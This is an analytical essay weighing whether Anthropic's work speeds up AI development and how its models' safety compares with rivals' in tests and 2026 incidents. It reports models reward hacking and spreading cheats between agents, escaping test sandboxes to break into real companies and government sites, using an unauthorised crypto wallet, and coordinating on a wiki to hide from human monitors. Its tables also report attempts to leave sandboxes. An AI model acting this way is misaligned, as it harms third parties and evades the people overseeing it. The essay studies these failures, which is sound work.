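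One LessWrong participant guessed that AI would arrive 5 to 10 years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, because other developers mostly follow them. The participant cited OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Many researchers had been experimenting with similar ideas, but other developers invested heavily only after OpenAI showed how well they worked.

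Suppose the guess is right, but that any one of the three companies would delay AI by only four months if it stopped alone. The three individual delays add up to one year. At least four more years depend on all three stopping, and no company would count those years when working out its own effect. Each could correctly say that its departure would achieve little, even though together they could delay AI by at least five years. A company that takes this seriously could offer to stop if the others did, and it would lose little if they refused.

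Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has conceded part of this point about his own choices. He said that criticism of his investing was fair from the perspective of functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do. On this view, Tallinn should ask what happens when everyone with similar concerns invests in AI and spends the profits on safety, not only what his own money changed.

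Tallinn doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest in Anthropic. He said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have found other investors. His investments also help pay for his donations to AI safety, which he thinks are needed most if AI advances quickly.

Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theories similar to functional decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased existential risk, or become biased in the company's favour. He doesn't think functional decision theory gives much guidance here, because people reason so differently that few of them are in effect making the same choice.

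Some employees may be harder to replace than money. Samin says dozens of people who work on making Anthropic's models more capable wouldn't do the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right and Anthropic closed, rivals couldn't simply hire them.

### Whether one company's exit would move the others

Like MIRI's Bourgon, Nanda doubted that much would change if only Anthropic stopped. Supporters of an exit argue that the industry would lose some researchers and computing power, and that the remaining companies would face one less competitor. But other companies could hire the researchers and use the computing power.

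Pace expected a larger effect on public opinion. He couldn't think of another company that had closed a multibillion-dollar business because it might cause human extinction. He thought such a decision would frighten many people, including employees of the other companies and their friends. Another participant agreed, as long as the company clearly explained why. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 but explained so little that outsiders couldn't tell whether safety had anything to do with it.

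Leaving could also backfire. If the company most responsive to moral criticism leaves, the remaining companies may care less about safety and be harder to persuade. There is little evidence either way. A machine learning expert in the discussion had stopped advancing AI about ten years earlier and still couldn't estimate how much difference stopping had made. The expert's good ideas might have sped up the field, or they might have had no effect.

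A frontier company is closer to Glover's Bertrand Russell than to his obscure scientist, so its departure would probably attract far more attention than an individual's. Anthropic's defenders rely on this prominence when they say it can influence its rivals and governments, which makes it harder for them to argue that nobody would follow if it stopped. They could reply that Anthropic can influence people for years if it stays, but would get only one chance by leaving. That is plausible, but it depends on how well Anthropic uses its influence, so the fact that someone worse would take its place isn't enough to support it.

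## Did Anthropic make AI advance faster?

The more Anthropic has shortened the time available to people working on safety, the more good its influence has to do. This lost time is *a* in the break-even condition. Amodei concedes that it isn't zero, so the dispute is about its size.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic committed to less in writing than many people remember. Its 2023 essay does not rule out releasing the best model in the world. In the essay, Anthropic said it did not publish most of its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating what its best models could do, and said it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had shrunk.

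Several people recall a stronger assurance. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern remembers a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 in more detail: Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. Mikhail Samin, who collected these accounts, adds that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression. When someone asked Anthropic employees about this at a social event, some said it had been a priority in practice for a while, but never an explicit commitment.

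These accounts are memories of private conversations, and nobody has produced a written promise. They aren't fully independent, because Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz's account had become public. But they agree on the substance, and the employees concede part of it in their answer.

If Anthropic did promise not to release models better than its rivals' public ones, its reason for doing so matters more for measuring acceleration than whether it broke the promise. Such a policy makes sense if beating a rival's model gives the rival a new reason to hurry and matching it does not. If Anthropic believed this in 2022, its own reasoning implies that later releases that beat its rivals' models put pressure on those rivals.

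The essay doesn't address this problem. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that the company, its funders and its staff would all face enormous incentives to accelerate AI development. Matuschak added that Anthropic had not discussed those incentives or explained how its actions would affect other developers.

### When Claude trailed and when it led

Anthropic's position has changed several times since it trained the first Claude.

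| Date | Model or product | Position relative to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | First Claude, kept in-house | Apparently ahead of anything the public could use |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | Weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, but could take in about 75,000 words at once, three times as much as ChatGPT |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Past the previous frontier, by Anthropic's own description |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | OpenAI releases a reasoning model first |
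| October 2024 | An agent that operates a computer | First on the market, but it worked poorly |
| February 2025 | Claude Code, a coding agent | Builds on Claude's existing popularity with programmers |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, with restricted access | Widely seen as the strongest model in existence |
| July to September 2026 | Opus 5 and Fable | A rough patch, while a new OpenAI model impressed users |
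| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | First in an independent ranking |

Even Remmelt Ellen, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, wrote that none of the company's product firsts in 2023 and 2024 was a major advance on the state of the art. Ellen objected more to the products' direction, because safety researchers a decade earlier would have warned against rushing to build agents that write code and browse the internet.

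Claude's later progress is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, collects METR's results for Claude. Claude 3 Opus managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half, and a year after that Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests could measure.

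Anthropic lists only its own models, so these figures show how quickly Claude improved but not who was ahead. Other evidence on that is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index described Mythos as the strongest model of its time. In September, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race, but his evidence was mostly commercial. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company's models had slipped in practical quality that same quarter, as users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first.

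The lead in AI keeps changing hands, which roughly limits how much Anthropic's own advances can speed up progress. They bring a given capability forward by no more than the length of Anthropic's lead at the time, and by nothing when it trails. If Claude were the best model and vanished tomorrow, the second-best would take its place. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can handle has been doubling about every four months, so a model that manages 16-hour tasks is about four months ahead of one that manages 8-hour tasks. The other routes of acceleration could add much more, because they change how fast everyone moves.

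### Pressure on rivals

The best-documented case of one company's release making others hurry is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but its leaders declined to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT appeared. They then declared a "code red". Meta's leaders had turned down their own researchers' requests for resources, but they also changed course after ChatGPT.

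Ellen uses this history to make the strongest case that Anthropic made AI advance faster, relying heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In 2019, before Anthropic existed, Amodei wanted OpenAI to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei planned to scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that OpenAI could use its lead to work on safety.

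The plan failed because Amodei didn't control what OpenAI did with the model. OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies became more interested in building models like it. Amodei and several future co-founders of Anthropic had also published the scaling laws, from which competitors could estimate roughly what they would gain from more data and computing power. Ellen argues that they went on to compete on capabilities at Anthropic, and that these two decisions lost more time than any later safety work could make up for.

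The founders' work on GPT-3 is grounds for a serious charge against them, but less so against the company. GPT-3 would exist without Anthropic, so a comparison of the world with and without the company has to start in 2021, when it was founded. The episode is more useful as a warning about the plan of getting ahead in order to be careful, since a lead gives more time for caution only if whoever holds it chooses to use it that way and rivals don't speed up in response.

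The evidence that Anthropic put pressure on its rivals is less direct. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describes how Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. Losing its lead to a smaller competitor gave OpenAI a reason to release better models sooner, but it already had reasons to do so, because it was competing with Google before Claude mattered to either company. To show that Anthropic changed the pace of AI development, a critic would need evidence that a particular Claude release changed a rival's launch date or budget, like the evidence about ChatGPT's effect on Google.

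### Money, chips and staff

Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end of it, according to You and Bye. Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion in May 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put it at $81 billion by the end of October.

Some of this revenue would have gone to OpenAI if Anthropic hadn't existed. You and Bye therefore also look at the two companies' combined run rate, which rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months or so of 2026. Anthropic accounted for about three-quarters of that increase. OpenAI still tripled its own run rate in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion, which suggests that Anthropic enlarged the market and didn't merely take customers from its rival. This isn't proof, because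 OpenAI might have grown even faster without Claude.

Investors have supplied even more money than customers. Mowshowitz calculates from the company's prospectus that by October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money, so most of that money's effect on the pace of AI is still to come. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, with about half due before the end of 2030.

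Whether those purchases speed up AI depends on the supply of chips. Factories can make only so many in a given year, and OpenAI or Google can't use a chip that Anthropic rents. Within that year, the purchases change who does the training more than how much training happens. Over several years, however, large orders give manufacturers and data-centre builders a reason to expand, which increases total computing power. A commitment running past 2030 mostly has this longer-term effect.

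Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The company warned investors that many of them had joined for its safety mission and might leave if they came to think it wasn't living up to its values. This is some evidence for the critics' claim that Anthropic draws people into frontier AI who would otherwise have stayed out. Only those people count towards acceleration, though, and plenty of engineers who like Anthropic's mission could have worked for Google DeepMind instead.

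### When AI does the research

Critics worry most about recursive self-improvement as a route to faster AI, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on it. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

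An eightfold increase in code doesn't mean that Anthropic builds models eight times faster. The Institute says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't speed up also limit how much faster the whole can go. If writing code were half the work of building a model and became eight times faster while nothing else changed, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

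In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The Institute thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result shows that Claude beats people at a well-defined task, not that real training runs have become 52 times cheaper.

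Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. The Institute took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude compared the suggestions with the researcher's choices and rated Mythos Preview's better 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

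In one of the experiments, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in alignment. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, automation would do less harm than the code figures suggest if it sped up alignment research as much as capability research. But safety problems suit automation only where someone can score the answers, and no one can do that for the questions MIRI thinks matter most.

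Automated research is also part of how Anthropic plans to make money. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting "closing the loop" (recursive self-improvement) at the core of the company's business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. The Institute expects that Anthropic would slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did so, and thinks that one company pausing alone would mostly change which company was ahead.

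Some readers discounted the Institute's account. *RSI Is the New AGI* collects several reactions, including one from Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school and saw some marketing in the account along with many sincere beliefs. It also quotes the analyst Michael Spencer's observation that the latest very large early investments had gone to start-ups pursuing the same idea. Anthropic can't have caused investments made before it published the account, but a prominent company reporting success may well attract more.

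### Whether rivals would have got there anyway

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its competitors had everything they needed to advance AI without it. Google had the transformer, enormous computing power and a large research staff. OpenAI kept the GPT-3 model and the supercomputer when Anthropic's founders left, and anyone could read the scaling laws. OpenAI also started the boom with ChatGPT and introduced reasoning models, which other developers hurried to copy.

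Ellen answers that having the means isn't the same as using them. Google had the means for years and held back. Hao reports a Chinese researcher's view that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without a clear idea of what it was for. This is a good reply about the period before ChatGPT, when companies weren't willing to spend enough. After 2022, every large technology company was willing. So the case that Anthropic's founders accelerated AI is considerably stronger for their years at OpenAI than for those at Anthropic.

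Anthropic also held models back. It had a working Claude in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT, and could have tried to start the AI boom itself. Not releasing Claude then may have delayed the boom by some months, but only until OpenAI released something similar. A company with a six-month lead can delay a capability's public release by about six months at most.

The restricted release of Mythos Preview in 2026 is a more complicated example. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. The restriction kept a powerful hacking tool from most potential attackers and gave defenders time to fix those vulnerabilities.

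Withholding Mythos Preview did much less to slow AI development. Staff whom Anthropic polled in March were already using the model for their own research, and the Institute's charts mark a period of internal access before the release. Rivals also learned that such a model was possible. Withholding a model from customers can slow imitation, and it gives up revenue that would have paid for the next model. But critics most fear the use of AI to build more advanced AI, and a company that keeps using its model to build the successor hasn't slowed that.

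Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, has defended the early scaling of language models on different grounds. If developers had gone more slowly while chips kept improving, unused computing power would have built up, and someone could later have scaled AI up suddenly. He thinks avoiding this "hardware overhang" was worth more than the extra safety work slower progress would have allowed. Ellen replies that using more chips makes manufacturers produce more of them. Christiano's argument was more plausible when AI used a small part of the world's computing power. A company with $900 billion of commitments is paying for new capacity as well as using idle capacity.

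### Comparisons with a world that nobody can see

Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI is hard to measure because we can't observe a world in which its founders stayed at OpenAI or left the field. Anthropic also grew at the same time as ChatGPT, reasoning models and a huge expansion in chip production, all of which could explain the same increase in pace. A few comparisons come closer to isolating Anthropic's effect, but each has a serious flaw.

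OpenAI lost several of the people who had led GPT-3 when Anthropic's founders left, but it still released ChatGPT less than two years later. That suggests a frontier company can replace even very good researchers fairly quickly. But the group that left started a competitor, so the episode doesn't show what happens when such people stop advancing AI altogether.

There was also a brief interruption in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Researchers could study whether customers moved to OpenAI or Google, which would help show how replaceable Claude is as a product. But Anthropic kept its chips and most of its staff, so the order is a poor test of how closing the company would affect the pace of research.

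A third comparison uses the trend in METR's results. The length of tasks that models can complete used to double every seven months, according to the Institute, and now doubles about every four. Claude went from tasks of an hour and a half to tasks of 12 hours in roughly a year, which is three doublings. Three doublings would have taken 21 months at the older pace, so AI reached this level about nine months sooner than the older trend predicted. The whole industry produced that speedup, and OpenAI's reasoning models are probably responsible for a good part of it. The older trend also doesn't show how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, because the company and its founders had contributed to that trend too.

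The other estimates of lost time are guesses. Ellen thinks OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, because other companies were reluctant to spend heavily before 2022. Ellen credits Amodei's group with removing most of the obstacles, but the estimate is of the effect of OpenAI's existence, not Anthropic's. Bensinger warns that Anthropic may take years off the time remaining, but that warning is mainly about what recursive self-improvement could do next. The guess on LessWrong of 5 to 10 years was for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopping together.

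Suppose Anthropic was responsible for a third of the nine months. At the earlier illustrative rate of half a percentage point of risk per month, those three months would add 1.5 points. Competing would still have lowered the risk in the moderate and low-risk cases, but not in the near-certain one. If Anthropic's total effect, including the future effects of its money and automated research, came to two years, it would add 12 points. Even in the moderate case, where the safer company's chance of leading lowered the risk by 5 points, Anthropic would need to remove at least 7 more in other ways to offset this.

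## How different companies' models behave in tests and incidents

Anthropic could make up for some of the time lost by speeding up AI if its models were less dangerous than its rivals'. Giving several companies' models the same test, and looking at how models have behaved in incidents, provides better evidence on this than the scorecards do.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the simulated scenarios covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). No model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often agreed to help with misuse.

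OpenAI tested whether Claude could be jailbroken (tricked into breaking its rules), invented facts, schemed, or put higher-ranking instructions first. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Claude generally did well at prioritizing instructions and often declined to answer when it might be wrong. Declining avoids errors but makes a model less useful.

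OpenAI had the most robust model but also several weaker ones, so an average for each company would have hidden important differences between its models. A gap between the companies would be easier to believe if all of one company's models had beaten all of the other's.

A larger comparison from the same year, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, had a similar result. It used more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The comparison did not measure how dangerous the models are.

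### Cheating that spreads between agents

A more recent paper, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), tested whether models from different companies share a fault called reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents used five OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Vaid also tried two small open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba.

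Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions banned writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. In some conditions, the agent could also open a record of its teammates' work, which showed that one had cheated and the system had accepted the result.

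OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In a separate experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. (Luna's starting rate was higher here mainly because Vaid had told the agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.)

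Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Every OpenAI model and both open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. Claude could probably have worked out how to cheat, since it recognised what was wrong with the test. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain the results.

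This is the clearest evidence in Anthropic's favour from any of these tests, and it comes from an outside researcher. But the true failure rate could be 3 or 4 per cent even after 84 clean runs. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and none from Google or xAI, and the OpenAI models tested were all older than GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship by October.

The companies' ranking may not be stable either. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Anthropic may have fixed the problem between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5, or the result may depend on the task. Together, the two experiments suggest that this fault has affected models from at least four developers and that at least one recent model avoids it in at least one setting.

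### Break-ins during testing

In 2026, several companies discovered that their models had entered real computer systems without permission. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth in September.

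All four of Anthropic's cases happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In its September assessment, Anthropic described what each model did.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software on purpose.
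- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model entered an outside organisation's system, then stopped when it realised the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it. The exercise wouldn't let it quit, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine.

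The third case is less reassuring than it sounds, because when Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about one time in twenty.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a fifth case from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Because the access was deliberate, a configuration error cannot explain this case.

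OpenAI has published a longer list of incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the money was in effect abandoned. In October, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

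The Australian government was especially angry about an OpenAI agent that entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files in June, but *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 July. He said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information.

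Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board, Fortune (2026) reports. In more than 15,000 edits, the agents swapped tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent pointed the others to a backup. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it hadn't disclosed the episode publicly.

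Models from Meta and Google have hacked other companies, as have models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes the Meta incident, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Comparing the two fullest records

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 4, covering 7 runs | 19 by mid-October |
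| Setting | Hacking exercises | Training and evaluation, including ordinary research tasks |
| Agents working together | None found | Yes, on the wiki |
| Attempts to hide from people | None found in these cases | Yes, on the wiki |
| Earliest case | January 2026, published in September | January 2026, published after July |
| How outsiders contributed | Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing records for METR | Researchers exposed the wiki episode |

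OpenAI's record looks worse than Anthropic's. Anthropic had told its models to attack something, and they attacked the wrong target. An OpenAI model got past a website's access controls when it was supposed to be researching hospital statistics, which is much harder to excuse. The agents on the wiki also resisted people who were trying to stop them, which is closer to what MIRI fears than anything in Anthropic's four cases.

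Some of this difference may come from opportunity. OpenAI's models could use the live internet during training and evaluation until OpenAI blocked it after these incidents, so they had more chances to misbehave there. Each of Anthropic's cases involved a single copy of Claude working alone, so they provide little evidence about whether Claude would conspire with others.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed its incidents quickly. Three of the four cases that OpenAI published in mid-October had happened in June, but it didn't learn of them until August or September. Anthropic's January case took about eight months to reach the public, longer than the Medicare breach took. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

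The companies' explanations also differ. Anthropic at first called its cases closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account and also blamed misalignment, in the form of recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue.

Anthropic had good grounds for changing its mind. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies rated 79 per cent of it as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge that they might be, but hardly changed what it did. It dropped the original plan only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet.

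OpenAI has also called its cases misalignment. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, suspects that OpenAI's automated graders rewarded successful cheating during earlier training. An experiment at Anthropic fits that suspicion. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic didn't run the simulation on OpenAI's models, so the results can't show which company's models are safer.

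Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its July account, but that account was wrong on an important point, and outsiders could not check it at the time. The company has since agreed to let METR investigate independently. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers will be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. If OpenAI granted similar access, the two companies could be compared without relying on their own accounts.

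### Companies that look harder find more

Counting incidents can make a company look less safe because it discloses more. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases taken from public documents, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its own models and three come from an OpenAI blog post.

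Anthropic describes individual incidents in more detail, and METR included only cases with enough detail to assess, so the case counts don't establish that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. A company with no published cases might have well-behaved models, or it might not be looking for incidents.

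A fair comparison needs to account for how often each model had the chance to do something wrong. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and six of those runs involved break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500. To compare this with OpenAI, we'd need the same figure for its models on equally difficult tasks, and an estimate of how many cases each search missed.

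Even deciding whose model was responsible can be difficult. The research lab Transluce found agents misusing American government websites. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce couldn't clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI. The published reports also leave some targets unnamed, so anyone adding up cases from different lists could count one breach twice.

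### Claude and the strike on Minab

A model can also contribute to harm by doing what a customer wants. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, a system made by the data company Palantir, to help choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

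Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, but nobody has publicly established whether Claude was involved in choosing the school. Officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

The Next Web reported in June that Amodei didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. He said that a human makes the final decision. That safeguard is weaker at 1,000 targets in a day, or about one every minute and a half, although many officers may have worked at once.

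The strike raises doubt about how much a careful developer can control once a customer has its model. If Anthropic's chief executive can't find out whether Claude contributed to the deaths of 120 children, the company can't correct any mistakes Claude may have made. The strike isn't evidence that Claude was misaligned, and it doesn't help rank Anthropic against companies whose models the military might have used instead.

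### Whether good behaviour will last

MIRI expects a model's good behaviour to break down once the model has options that its training didn't prepare it for. Anthropic's incidents were a small example. Claude unexpectedly had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't shown what the models would do. Anthropic had never tested them on a hacking exercise that had no permitted way to succeed and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

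It has since added such tests. In one, the model gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the rules. In another, it gets an ordinary coding task that it can't finish without testing the limits of its sandbox, the isolated space it is meant to stay in. All the tests are simulated. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
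|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But they vary widely for models from a single company. Opus 4.7's results were a very poor guide to Mythos 5's, which in turn were too pessimistic a guide to Mythos 5.1's. Any average difference between Anthropic and OpenAI would have to be large to stand out from this variation.

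A choice Anthropic made partly explains Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic trained two versions, only one of which was trained on tasks designed to teach it to accept failure and respect limits. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

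Amodei could point to this as support for his view that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models. In a later experiment, Anthropic scored models from 1 to 10 on how badly they twisted evidence to suit themselves, in situations they hadn't trained on. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of the alignment practice averaged about 2.8. So the training improved behaviour beyond the situations it covered, which is some evidence against the idea that good behaviour never carries over.

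A critic could cite the same episode against Anthropic. The company with the best reputation for safety chose the more convenient model, on evidence that seemed reasonable at the time, and discovered its mistake only after the model had attacked real systems. Anthropic could then study the failure and train better models, but MIRI worries about a failure that would leave nobody alive to do so.

The improvement in newer models is also hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake. They might behave well in a real emergency, but a model that acts on its guess about whether a situation is real is hard to test, since more capable models will probably guess better. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when researchers described their question as a private note, and 13 per cent otherwise.

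We learn more from bad results than from good ones, because a model that breaks into a real company shows that its developer lacks control over it, while a model can pass every test without being safe. Claude's perfect record in Vaid's experiment is good evidence about how it handles faulty programming tests in 2026, but much weaker evidence about a system that could outwit the people testing it. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI wrote in September that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

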